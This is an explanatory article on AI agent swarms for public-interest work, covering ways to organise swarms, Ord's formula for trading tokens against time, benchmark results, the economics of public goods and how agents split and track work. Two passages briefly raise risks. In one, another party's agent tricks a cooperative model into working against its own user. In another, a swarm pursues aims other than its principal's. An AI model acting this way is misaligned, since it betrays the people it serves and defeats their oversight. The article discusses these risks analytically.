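# Agent swarms for public-good tasks: possible benefits, coordination problems and reliability

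## What an agent swarm is, and which tasks are public goods

An agent swarm is a group of AI agents, from a handful to many thousands, that work on one job at the same time and can pass work or messages to each other. CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm"*, gave hospital administration and biomedical research as possible uses. Other candidates are open mathematics, the security of free software, reviews of medical evidence and public policy analysis. Such work benefits many people, few of whom pay for it. How useful a swarm is for this work depends partly on how the agents cooperate and partly on the task.

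An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools, to reach a goal someone gave it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps as a loop. The model reads the history of the job so far, chooses an action, such as searching the web or running code, and receives an observation in return. The action and observation are added to the history, which the model reads before choosing again.

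All of that history takes up tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of a word, and developers use token counts to measure how much computation a job used. A model's context window is the limit on how much text it can attend to at once. When the history exceeds that limit, the software has to remove something, and the agent continues without it.

A swarm can get around the limit because ten agents have ten context windows, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. It also saves time. In Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that models do better the longer they work on an answer, but that nobody wants to wait three years for one. Several agents working in parallel can do that work sooner. Brown conceded that this is less efficient, since no single agent has all the context. Kim and colleagues call the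 loss a coordination tax, which arises because agents lose details when they compress what they know into messages.

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a job, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, such as a hospital or the foundation behind a piece of free software.

### Four ways to organise a swarm

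Kim and colleagues sort swarms by who can send messages to whom. Suppose ten agents are available to search a free encryption library for security flaws.

If the agents work independently, each searches alone and sends its findings to a collecting step at the end. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, this step joined the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so one agent's false alarm would go into the final report. Two agents might also spend the whole session on the same file without knowing it.

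In the centralised form, an orchestrator divides the library among the other nine agents, reads what they find and can send any of them back for another round. In some designs it can also overrule them. Because the orchestrator reads every finding, it has a chance to catch false alarms. But this means every finding passes through one agent's context window, which gets more crowded as the swarm grows.

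Decentralised swarms have no orchestrator. The agents are peers that message each other, and in the experiments they debated in rounds to reach a consensus. The number of possible pairwise conversations grows quickly, from 45 with ten agents to 499,500 with a thousand. A hybrid swarm keeps the orchestrator but lets the workers exchange some messages directly, so an agent that finds a suspicious function can warn the agent reading the code that calls it.

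These forms describe swarms that serve one principal. Groups of agents that serve many principals are different, even when their messages look similar. Management professor Ethan Mollick writes in his newsletter One Useful Thing that Muse, a personal agent from Meta, noticed that one of his airline credits was about to expire and, when he asked, contacted American Airlines for an extension. If the airline also uses an agent, the two agents exchange messages but don't share a task. An agent malfunctions if it hides a fact from other agents in its swarm, but an agent that hides its owner's highest price from a seller is doing what its owner wants. Models may not distinguish these situations. The newsletter Understanding AI raises the possibility that a stranger's agent could trick a model trained to cooperate into working against its own user.

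Even a swarm with a single principal may pursue some other aim than the principal's. Economists call this risk, which comes with any delegation, the principal-agent problem. In Mollick's view, agents in a swarm have little of this problem among themselves, since they do not seek promotion or protect their own areas of responsibility. The problem arises between the swarm and the people it works for.

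### From hand-built teams to trained cooperation

In 2025, people designed the agent teams. A slide from OpenAI's developer conference that year, reproduced by Understanding AI, shows a strict architecture and a formal hierarchy, and Kim and colleagues also fixed in advance which agents could talk to which. Brown, who led OpenAI's multi-agent team, already disliked this approach. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a June 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, he called existing methods "very heuristic" and said they ignored the bitter lesson, the repeated finding in AI research that learning and more computation eventually outperform hand-written rules. He compared the AIs of the day to cavemen, who had the same anatomy as modern humans but built no semiconductors. He argued that the difference came from billions of people cooperating and competing over thousands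 of years, and he thought AIs could go through something similar.

By 2026 OpenAI had begun sometimes training its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to achieve objectives together, according to Understanding AI's account of Brown's recent interviews. Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. He attributed the improvement mainly to more general and more powerful models and did not say what else OpenAI had done, so outsiders cannot tell how much the shared training contributed.

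Mollick now says he was wrong to tell readers over the previous year that they would have to manage agents as if building a company, with careful thought about who does what. When he asked Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to brainstorm ideas for an article, it started three agents. When he sketched three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen agents and worked out the rest. He also cites OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes equations, in which thousands of agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages with very little structure.

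This evidence is weak on the question that matters most for public goods, which is how well self-organising agents handle long, unglamorous work. Brainstorming an article is a short job and a famous theorem is a glamorous one, and Mollick admits that he does not know how well the agents would do on work that is neither. Such work includes much of the upkeep of free software and the screening of medical studies.

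### Public goods and why markets undersupply them

Economists define a public good by two properties, now called non-rivalry and non-excludability. Paul Samuelson described the first in 1954, when he wrote of a good for which each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption of that good" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*). Richard Musgrave added the second, which means that nobody can keep people who did not pay from enjoying the good. He did much to shape the usual textbook understanding of public goods, according to *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the Crystallization of the Standard Rationale for Public Goods*. A mathematical theorem has both properties, because one engineer's use of it leaves just as much for the next, and after publication it is hard to stop anyone from using it.

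Markets tend to undersupply such goods, and the encyclopedia shows why with a two-person example. Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the cost, both come out ahead. If only one pays, that person loses 50 while the other listens for free. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and there is no station. The table gives these payoffs, then those for the same game at a cost of 80.

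| Who pays | Station costs 150 | Station costs 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both, half each | Bob 25, Sally 25 | Bob 60, Sally 60 |
| Bob alone | Bob −50, Sally 100 | Bob 20, Sally 100 |
| Neither | Bob 0, Sally 0 | Bob 0, Sally 0 |

At a price of 80, Bob would still rather that Sally paid. But if she refuses, he gains 20 by paying for the whole station himself, so it no longer depends on an agreement between them. Cheap agent labour could have the same effect. If a swarm can repair a free software library for less than one large user would lose from the fault, that user has a reason to pay for the repair, and everyone else gets it free.

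A lower cost does not always mean that someone will provide a public good. If the cost of a station fell from 250 to 150, the station would become worth building, but still nobody would build it. When the benefit is spread thinly across millions of people, as it is with much medical evidence, the cost might have to fall almost to zero before any one of them would pay it. Labour is also only part of the cost, since somebody still has to check the repair and install it. Agent labour can itself be expensive. Understanding AI reports that runs with thousands of agents cost so much that OpenAI has not tested whether a smaller swarm would have done nearly as well as the one in its largest mathematics run.

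Governments can pay for public goods out of taxes, but they have trouble finding out how much to supply, because people have a reason to understate what a good is worth to them. Cheaper labour does not remove that difficulty, because someone still has to decide which theorem, library or disease the swarm should work on.

Few goods meet both conditions perfectly. The economist James Buchanan, in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, called the orthodox definition "highly restrictive". Which goods qualify also changes with law and technology. A patent can exclude people from using an idea, and digital technology has made it possible to exclude non-payers from radio broadcasts.

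Much public-interest work falls outside the strict definition of a public good. A medical review behind a journal's paywall is a club good, which is non-rival but excludable. Hospital admission serves one patient at a time, though everyone gains from living among healthy people. A briefing for a minister may stay secret, in which case the public receives only the resulting policy, which nobody can opt out of, including those it harms. The broader idea of public-interest work is more useful for choosing a swarm's tasks, although the strict definition is better for predicting which tasks nobody will pay for.

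### Two questions to ask of a task

Does the job divide into parts that agents can do at the same time? Can someone check the result with much less work than it took to produce?

Kim and colleagues directly tested the effect of dividing work among agents by comparing lone agents with teams of all four forms, using the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. On a test of entry-level financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator averaged 0.631, 80.8% higher than the lone agent's 0.349, because several agents could look into different sources at once. On PlanCraft, a planning test set in the game Minecraft, independent teams averaged 0.170, 70% lower than the lone agent's 0.568, and every other form of team also scored lower than the lone agent.

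The transcripts suggest why. To build a stone wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could see the inventory. The experimenters used models from 2025 and earlier in teams with a fixed design, so newer models may waste less effort. But extra agents have little to do when each step depends on the one before.

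Checking matters during a job as well as at the end, when agents may have produced results faster than people can read them. Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams of agents helped most on long tasks where progress could be checked along the way. In *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, Xu (许) reports a related point from Brown, that mathematics has clear, easily verified goals and needs almost nothing but thinking, while machine-learning research has to wait for experiments that often run one after another.

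Four tasks show how the answers can differ.

| Task | Does it divide? | Can someone check it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Partly. Agents can try separate routes or prove separate lemmas, but everything may hang on one idea | Yes, if the proof is in a formal language that a proof checker can read |
| Patching free software | Yes across many faults, much less within one | Partly. Tests are cheap to run but miss some errors |
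| Reviewing medical evidence | Yes for finding and reading studies, less for the final judgement | No. An expert has to go back to the studies |
| Advising on policy | Partly. Fact-finding divides, while the trade-offs depend on each other | No. Results take years, and people disagree about what counts as a good one |

Kim and colleagues' results give some support to the entry for software. On a benchmark in which each task is a single real issue from the code-sharing site GitHub, every kind of team did 2% to 15% worse than a lone agent. They used only 20 issues per configuration, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, the result suggests that a swarm would do more good if its agents worked separately on hundreds of different faults than if they all worked on one.

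A task's place in the table also depends on how people set up the task. A mathematician has to read a prose proof line by line, which can take far longer than running a proof checker on a formal one. A medical review becomes easier to check if the agents record the passage that led them to exclude each study.

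## How much speed and quality extra agents buy

Ten agents rarely finish a job ten times as fast as one. *Swarm Scaling* (2026), an essay by Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, quantifies the shortfall. Clark (2026) quotes its main results in *Import AI 475*. Ord sees swarms as a new kind of inference scaling, which means getting better answers from a trained model by letting it use more computation. A swarm does this by running more agents at once, while a lone agent does it by working longer.

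### A formula for trading tokens against time

Economists have studied how extra people finish a project sooner but use more hours of labour in total. Ord borrows their measure of this loss, the parallelisation exponent λ (lambda), which they call the "stepping on toes" parameter. If N agents share a job that one agent could do alone, then:

time = one agent's time ÷ N^λ

tokens = one agent's tokens × N^(1−λ)

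The second line follows from the first because N agents use tokens N times as fast as one agent but run for only 1/N^λ of the time, so they use N/N^λ = N^(1−λ) times as many tokens. Ten agents take a tenth of the time and use the same number of tokens as one agent when λ is 1, but they take just as long and use ten times as many tokens when λ is 0.

In Ord's example, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as a lone agent to reach the same performance. Each agent therefore used half as many tokens as the lone agent, and because the four run at the same time, the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. Four agents give a speedup of 2, which is 4 to the power 0.5, so λ is 0.5. Understanding AI reports that Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which is similar to economists' estimates for human teams. At those values, ten agents do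 as much as one agent working three to five times as long.

Suppose a job would take one agent 1,000 hours, or about six weeks without a break. With a λ of 0.6, 100 agents would finish it about 16 times as fast (100^0.6), in 63 hours, but would use about 6,300 agent-hours. The table gives the results for other swarm sizes.

| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 316 hours, 3,160 agent-hours | 251 hours, 2,510 agent-hours | 200 hours, 2,000 agent-hours | 100 hours, 1,000 agent-hours |
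| 100 | 100 hours, 10,000 agent-hours | 63 hours, 6,310 agent-hours | 40 hours, 3,980 agent-hours | 10 hours, 1,000 agent-hours |
| 1,000 | 32 hours, 31,600 agent-hours | 16 hours, 15,800 agent-hours | 8 hours, 7,940 agent-hours | 1 hour, 1,000 agent-hours |

At a λ of 0.6, each doubling of the swarm cuts the time by 34% and increases token use by 32%, regardless of the swarm's starting size.

The formula cannot hold for every swarm size, because it has no minimum time. If an orchestrator needs ten hours to read and combine the results, adding workers cannot bring the total below ten hours. Extra agents can also make the result worse. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* describes a game from NTT Research and Harvard in which each agent sees part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups could not gather enough evidence, and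 larger ones split into opposing camps.

The value of λ also depends on how people organise the swarm. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a swarm rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation alone. Cursor's earlier swarm had struggled with this task. According to *Cursor Agent Swarms*, the old swarm saved 68,000 sets of changes and had more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' edits. The new one, using the same model, saved 1,000 sets of changes and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts. It wrote 9,908 lines of code, compared with the old one's 64,305. These are a company's figures about its own product, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

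### Why separate items lose less

An agent that reads one medical study usually doesn't need to know what another agent found in the next. If a hundred agents each take a different set of studies, they don't need to send messages, wait for each other or repeat each other's work. For a job like this, λ comes close to 1. Searching thousands of free software libraries for the same known fault is similar.

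Some losses remain because every agent has to read the instructions, something has to join the outputs, and the job ends only when the slowest agent has finished. *Assembling the CREW* (2026) calculates the effect of slow replies from the computers that run the model. If each agent has a probability p of a delay, the probability that none of M agents is delayed is (1−p)^M. With p at 5%, a group of ten has a 40% chance that at least one agent is late, and a group of a hundred is almost certain to be held up. The harm is limited because the group waits only for the longest delay, not the sum of them. The researchers also tested one to five agents on writing the related-work sections of scientific papers. As agents were added, the time rose mildly and then levelled off, while quality generally improved.

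A swarm may even need fewer tokens than a lone agent. In a run described in Doubleword's *Agent swarm*, each file in a collection went to exactly one worker. The swarm used 5.6 million tokens, 2.3 times the number needed to read every file once. Doubleword, which sells access to models, projected that a lone agent would use about 300 million, because an agent re-sends its growing history to the model at every step. That would put λ above 1. The comparison favors the swarm, however. Doubleword used a different model for the lone agent and projected its total from a run that covered about 7% of the files. A lone agent that cleared its history after each file would also avoid most of the re-reading, although it would still be slower than many agents working at once.

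### What the experiments measured

Anthropic tested teams of 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents on tasks lasting up to 24 hours. The biggest improvement came between one agent and ten, as Understanding AI reports, and the gains after that were much smaller. This is the largest published comparison of fixed team sizes, according to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in groups. The results are in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, the document on abilities and risks that Anthropic released with the model.

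With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Ord's formula can be used to roughly estimate the tradeoff. At a λ of 0.6, ten agents need about eight hours to match what a hundred do in two, but they use only 80 agent-hours instead of 200, which makes ten the better choice for a principal who can wait the extra six hours.

Anthropic's larger teams had more computing power as well as more agents. Kim and colleagues separated the two effects by giving lone agents and teams the same total token budget, which averaged about 4,800 per trial. They tested 260 configurations, each combining one model, one form of organisation and one of six benchmarks. Beyond the large gain in financial analysis and the large loss in Minecraft planning, most differences were modest. On web research, peers that debated did 9.2% better than a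 lone agent, while agents working independently did 35% worse. On common office tasks, teams ranged from 11% worse to 6% better. On command-line tasks, independent agents did 1.7% better than a lone agent, and teams with an orchestrator did 19.2% worse. Overall, teams averaged 0.3% worse than lone agents.

An average near zero is slightly better than Ord's formula predicts. At a λ of 0.6, three agents sharing one agent's budget should do only as well as a lone agent with 64% of that budget. The financial result does not fit any λ below 1, because the teams did much better than a lone agent with the same number of tokens. So on some tasks, dividing the work improves quality as well as speed.

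Communication used much of the budget. Lone agents took an average of 7.2 turns, each a round of reasoning and response. Independent teams took 11.4, teams with an orchestrator 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows with the number of agents to the power 1.724, so doubling a team roughly triples its turns, and a team of ten would need about 157. They concluded that, on a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four each have too little left for reasoning.

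That limit probably applies only to small budgets like theirs. Anthropic's teams had hours to work, and ten agents still did much better than one. The curve also runs through averages that hide large differences. For example, three agents took 11.4 turns when they worked independently and 26.1 when they debated. But communication seems to grow faster than the team in other settings too. *Avalon-M1* found that in organisations of agents, public messages grew faster than the number of agents, while the amount of code grew more slowly.

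Kim and colleagues also tried to predict how well a given team would do. Their fitted model explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations held back from the fitting (an R² of 0.373, where 1 would be perfect). A much simpler model, which uses only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so measuring how the agents coordinated added very little. An earlier version of the study, with 180 configurations on four benchmarks, reported 0.524, so the fit became worse when they added new kinds of task. The fitted model is better at ranking. It picked the best form of organisation for 87% of the held-back configurations, compared with 20% for guessing. It could help someone choose between swarm designs for a familiar kind of job, but it would be a poor guide to how well a swarm will handle a medical review.

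The same study suggests that teams stop helping once a lone agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to improve. Newer models exceed that rate on many tests, so the rule implies that swarms would not help there. Results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, give some reason to doubt the rule. The figures for the two Claude models come from R&D World (2026). Those for Kimi K2.5, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, come from Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*.

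| Model | Lone agent | Several agents | Points gained | Share of the lone agent's misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 | 4.2 | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 5.3 | 44% |

All three models scored well above 45% alone, and all three improved with extra agents. The stronger models gained far fewer points, but Mythos 5 cut its misses by almost the same proportion as Kimi did. Because these companies did not hold the token budget fixed, the extra agents may have helped mainly by adding computation.

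The same doubt applies to the result that first made swarms popular. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its research system, in which one agent directed several others, did 90.2% better than a lone agent. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, the system used 3.75 times as many tokens as a lone agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. Epoch AI argues that a lone agent could not have used that many tokens well, because models at the time handled very long histories badly. On that view, the swarm was a way to use more tokens on one question.

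### Do swarms only save time?

Ramez Naam, a futurist, argues that extra agents speed up work but do much less to help a model solve harder problems. His argument rests on how quickly returns diminish. If output grows as the input to the power 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. At a power of 0.1, it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns are weaker in the long run, because each tenfold increase in input adds the same fixed amount of output. Some curves are weaker still, with each tenfold increase adding less than the one before. Naam thinks the clearest evidence about large teams points to a logarithmic curve or something worse.

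He notes that at OpenAI, token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew by only 60%, which means experiments grew in proportion to token use raised to a power of about 0.1. But experiments also need computers and time, so the figure may reflect a shortage of those more than any weakness of agents.

Naam's pessimism and Ord's formula are more compatible than they first appear. Suppose a lone agent gains five points on a test each time it works ten times as long. At a λ of 0.6, ten agents are worth one agent working four times as long, so they gain three points. A hundred agents gain six. The same λ that cuts six weeks of work to three days therefore adds only a few points to the score. Anthropic's results look even weaker, because going from 10 agents to 100 helped less than going from 1 to 10, while the formula predicts equal gains. The teams may have been close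 to the maximum score.

Naam's main concern is whether swarms could set off runaway progress in AI research, which would require very strong returns. Most public-good work is useful with much weaker returns. If a swarm finds three more serious flaws in a widely used encryption library, the library's users benefit even if the next three cost ten times as much to find.

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown also thinks the swarm contributed little to the company's result on the Navier–Stokes equations. He credited the underlying model and said, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." The 10% is a judgement, not a measurement, and *Avalon-M1* points out that nobody tried the problem with a single agent.

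Anthropic's work on software security provides better support for Brown's view. A coordinated swarm found 266 vulnerabilities when it ran on the model Mythos Preview and 41 when it ran on Opus 4.8, so the choice of model mattered a great deal. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview as separate agents that did not coordinate, and they found 21. Anthropic had told these agents to look only in certain parts of the code, so we can't attribute the whole difference to coordination.

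The main evidence on the other side is the September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, which compared several arrangements of cooperating agents with individual agents that had plenty of time and resources. Teams still scored higher on some benchmarks, and on one task the lone agent never finished. Ord's formula doesn't apply to such a task, because it starts from the time one agent would take. Understanding AI warns that the result rests on a few examples and calls the question open.

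A lone agent could be getting stuck because its history fills up with steps it no longer needs. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), researchers sampled steps from long jobs and had a judge mark which earlier steps the agent still needed. As the history grew from about 5 steps to about 30, the number still needed rose only from 1.4 to 3.0, so late in a job about nine-tenths of the history was irrelevant to what the agent was doing. The lone agents also devoted at most 14% of their output to checking their work, mostly at the end. A team can assign the checking to an agent with a short history and have it start early.

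The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents* reports similar evidence from experiments at Stanford. Teams beat a lone agent when researchers had badly corrupted the text it had to read, because splitting up the work helped to pick out what was relevant. Teams built on weaker models gained more. If lone agents struggle mainly because their memory is crowded, swarms will lose some of their advantage as lone agents get better at deciding what to keep.

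Another possibility is that teams do better simply because they get more attempts. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) tested this on planning problems by comparing a team of three with a lone agent and with the best of three separate attempts. The team met the required standard in 39 of 40 runs, the lone agent in 32 and the best of three in 31. Extra attempts had not helped, so the gain came from working together. On a problem twice the size, a team of six succeeded 19 times, the lone agent 9 times and the best of six separate attempts 16 times, so most of the gain there came from having more attempts.

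On the smaller problems, the team took about as long as the lone agent in the typical run but had fewer very slow runs. On the first map, the team cost $0.23 per run, 44% more than the lone agent's $0.16, so the principal was paying extra mainly for reliability.

Swarms can also combine cooperation with repeated attempts. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to use a budget of 100 agents: 100 agents working alone, one team of 100, or ten separate teams of ten, keeping the best result each time. The agents used a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, on 12 long tasks that included formal proofs and finding ways to exploit software flaws. The ten teams beat the 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and beat the single team on all four tasks where the researchers tried one that large.

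The best of many attempts by lone agents or small teams can outscore a single attempt by a large team, even if the large team scores higher on average. In an invented example, 100 agents can work alone, in ten teams of ten or as one team of 100. Lone agents score 40 on average, teams of ten score 55 and the team of 100 scores 62, and repeated runs of the first two have a standard deviation of 10 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of ten about 1.5. The best lone agent would then score about 65 and the best team of ten about 70, while the team of 100, with only one attempt, would score 62 on average.

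The method works only if a verifier can score every attempt, since otherwise nobody knows which result to keep. It therefore suits formal proofs far better than policy advice. It may also help organisations with little money, because at the same dollar cost, these teams of small-model agents beat a frontier model (one of the most capable available) on half the tasks.

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to give a single agent a swarm's entire token budget and a good way to clear its memory, then see whether it ever catches up. The Microsoft and Berkeley experiments come close to that test. They make it likely that some swarms can do what a single agent of the same model cannot, at least on long jobs with ways to check progress. But speed and extra computation are enough to explain most of the gains measured so far.

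### When is speed worth paying for?

If a swarm only saves time, the right number of agents depends on what it costs to wait. Say that an hour of one agent's work costs c and an hour of delay costs v. As the swarm grows, the token bill rises in proportion to N^(1−λ) and the cost of waiting falls in proportion to N^(−λ). The total is lowest when

N = (v ÷ c) × λ ÷ (1 − λ)

If an agent-hour costs $10, an hour of delay costs $1,000 and λ is 0.6, the best swarm size is 150 agents. The 1,000-hour job then takes about 50 hours and costs $74,000 in agent time. If an hour of delay costs only $10, the best size is one or two agents. The best size doesn't depend on the length of the job.

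When agents work on a public good, most of the harm from delay falls on people other than the one paying for the agents. A software foundation pays for the tokens, while the risk from an unrepaired flaw falls on millions of users who pay nothing. If the foundation counts only its own losses, it will choose a swarm that is too small and works too slowly, just as public goods are undersupplied when those who pay for them ignore the benefits to others.

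The strongest case for using a large swarm is finding serious flaws in widely used software. Attackers can search the same public code, and each day a flaw goes unrepaired gives them more time to find and exploit it. Agents can also split much of the search by project, so λ is high and the extra speed costs little. A faster search does less good if the volunteers who maintain the software cannot keep up with the reports.

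A review of medical evidence is much more urgent during an epidemic, when doctors are already choosing between treatments, than when a committee updates its guidance every few years. Even in an emergency, it would make sense to use many agents to screen studies, since each study can be screened separately, and only a few for the final synthesis.

Policy analysis often has a deadline. If a parliament votes on Friday, an analysis that arrives the following Monday is almost worthless, so it is worth paying for enough agents to finish by Thursday. There is little reason to pay for additional agents to finish by Tuesday, unless someone needs the extra days to check the work.

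Most open problems in mathematics are not urgent. If a conjecture has stood for fifty years, little is lost when ten agents take a month to prove it instead of a thousand taking two days. At a λ of 0.6, the smaller swarm would use about a sixth of the tokens. A large swarm makes more sense if a lone agent or a small team would never find the proof, but then the reason to use it is its ability rather than its speed.

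Extra agents speed up work least when they have to wait for the physical world. A trial that follows patients for a year still takes a year, no matter how many agents are available to analyze the results. Brown does not expect swarms to make even AI research a hundred times faster soon, though he does not rule out a threefold gain.

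## Dividing the work and passing information between agents

Suppose a swarm has to make a free encryption library accept longer keys. One agent changes the function that creates keys, another changes the code that saves them to disk, and a third updates the tests. The saving code depends on the exact format of the new keys, so the agent working on it has to find out or guess that format. If a backup tool also reads saved keys and no agent's instructions mention it, the tool may stop working without any agent noticing.

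Problems like these cause part of the lost effort that Ord's λ measures. To avoid them, an orchestrator or a person has to split the job, record which parts depend on which, give each part an owner, keep a shared record of what the agents have learned and merge the results. Most of these difficulties are old. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) point out in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that researchers studying groups of software agents had identified communication and coordination overhead as central problems decades before language models. The difference now is that agents get their roles in ordinary prose and send each other messages that follow no formal rules.

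### Splitting the job

A good split keeps closely connected work together. In the encryption library, one agent could write the code for both creating and saving keys while another writes the documentation. The first agent would have more to do and the second would finish early, but they would rarely need to exchange messages. A more even split would keep both agents busy but might require a message every time the key format changed.

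A job is hard to divide well before anyone has looked at it closely. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* compared six common ways of organising a team, including a pipeline of fixed roles, a chain of agents and a lead agent that delegates. All six used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 45 command-line tasks. According to a judge model that read every step, the teams went off track two to five times as often as a lone agent. Nearly all of these wasted steps repeated something an agent had already tried. The researchers think this happened because designers had fixed the roles and the order of work before anyone understood the task.

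Cursor had a similar problem when it used agents to build a web browser. According to its *Towards self-driving codebases*, the project overwhelmed a single agent, so the company created separate roles for planning, doing and evaluating the work. In the final design, a root planner passes parts of the project to subplanners, which pass tasks to workers. This meant a subplanner responsible for displaying text could read the relevant code before dividing up the work.

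### Recording what depends on what

In a dependency graph, each task is a node, and a line between two nodes means that one needs the other's result. In the encryption example, the graph would show the agents that the saving code has to wait for the key format, whereas a list of tasks would show only what to change.

*Goal-Aware* describes a system that builds the graph as the work goes on. The graph starts with a single node for the whole job. When the agent working on a node finds that something else has to happen first, it proposes a subtask with its own goal, a completion test and a list of the results it needs. Ordinary software checks the proposal and adds it to the graph. An agent can start on a node once the results that node needs have passed their tests, and it receives only those results instead of everything the swarm has produced. The agent also keeps the original instruction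 in its context, which makes it less likely to lose sight of the overall job.

In the six teams without such a graph, between 4% and 30% of messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them. The share was highest where the system compressed messages most. Yet agents that had just received a task often lacked the background for it, and their tool calls failed up to 2.3 times as often in their first two steps as later. The researchers report that their system did better than the alternatives they tested on two sets of software tasks, and that it used fewer tokens than the other teams on tasks that both completed. They were evaluating their own design, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

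A plan may also be of little use if agents cannot revise it. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game and gave them jobs that needed several characters with different skills. In one job, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge the bars into swords. Each agent takes one action per round and has 25 to 55 rounds, depending on the job. It can learn what its teammates are thinking only from their chat messages. The table gives results for Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models.

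| Arrangement | Jobs completed |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| Team with a shared plan but no messages | 17.6% |
| Team with neither a plan nor messages | 22.9% |
| One agent with every role | 28.6% |
| Team with messages | 52.0% |
| Team with messages and one agent that reads them all and coordinates | 60.0% |

Teams that could not send messages did slightly worse when they had a plan written by a person. Shu and colleagues suggest that agents with the plan waited for steps that others had not finished, while agents without one acted on what they saw. This may be right, but the difference is too small to rely on. The percentages match counts out of about 35 jobs rather than the full 100, so the difference would be only two jobs. The benefit of messages is much clearer. The team with messages completed 54.3% of a subset of 35 jobs.

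The result for one agent is harder to interpret because the agent may have run out of time. A team of ten takes ten actions in each round, while a lone agent appears to get only one.

### Giving every part an owner

An owner is the agent responsible for a part until it passes its check. Work that doesn't belong to any single part can easily end up without an owner. In the encryption example, somebody has to confirm that the saving code can read the new keys, even if both parts pass their own tests.

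Checking is an especially important job to assign. *Goal-Aware* also sorted 193 runs by lone agents into three equal groups by the share of their output that went on checking. The group that checked least passed 36% of its tasks, and the group that checked most passed 74%. Extra checking may not have caused the whole difference, since agents that are doing well may have more time to check. But every successful run included some checking. A swarm could do less checking than a lone agent if each member leaves it to the others.

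Agents can also spend too long deciding who should do a task. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test in which the start-up funder Y Combinator and Olam Labs gave 50 agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to build a civilisation in Minecraft. Four of the agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

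The meeting took only 44 agent-minutes out of 150 agent-hours, but the experimenters said they had seen similar behaviour in coding agents. If nobody had owned the bone meal, the worst likely result would have been two agents trying to use it. Conflicting changes to a file that defines the format of encryption keys could break the whole library, so appointing an owner for that file makes much more sense.

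### Keeping a common record

Agents need a way to know what the others have already done. In AgentWorld, they could learn this only through the chat, and Shu and colleagues categorized 61 errors in the messages Gemini 3 Flash sent.

| Type of error | Messages |
|---|---|
| Out of date or redundant, such as asking for sticks to make a staff that already existed | 23 |
| Mistaking an agent's role or asking the wrong agent for materials | 10 |
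| Giving a wrong fact, such as the wrong item name | 9 |
| Declaring the job finished too early | 7 |
| Polite chatter with no useful information | 7 |
| Contradictory instructions or a hopeless strategy | 5 |

A shared list of finished work would probably prevent many of the out-of-date messages. It would be less effective against factual errors, because an agent that reports the wrong item in a chat can also write it in the list, where more agents will read it.

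Sending more messages did not reliably help. GPT-5 Mini sent about 44 per job and completed 36% of the jobs, while Gemini sent 11 and completed 52%. DeepSeek R1-70B sent the fewest, between seven and eight, and completed only 20%. It also sent its first message in the fifth round on average, while the other models started in the first or second. The models also differ in general ability, so these figures do not establish the best number of messages.

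The same study estimated how much of the agents' activity was useful. A judge model starts from the action that completed a job, such as forging a sword, and works back through the rounds. It marks every earlier action that helped to make a marked action possible. The score is the number of marked actions divided by the total:

collaboration effectiveness = useful actions ÷ all actions

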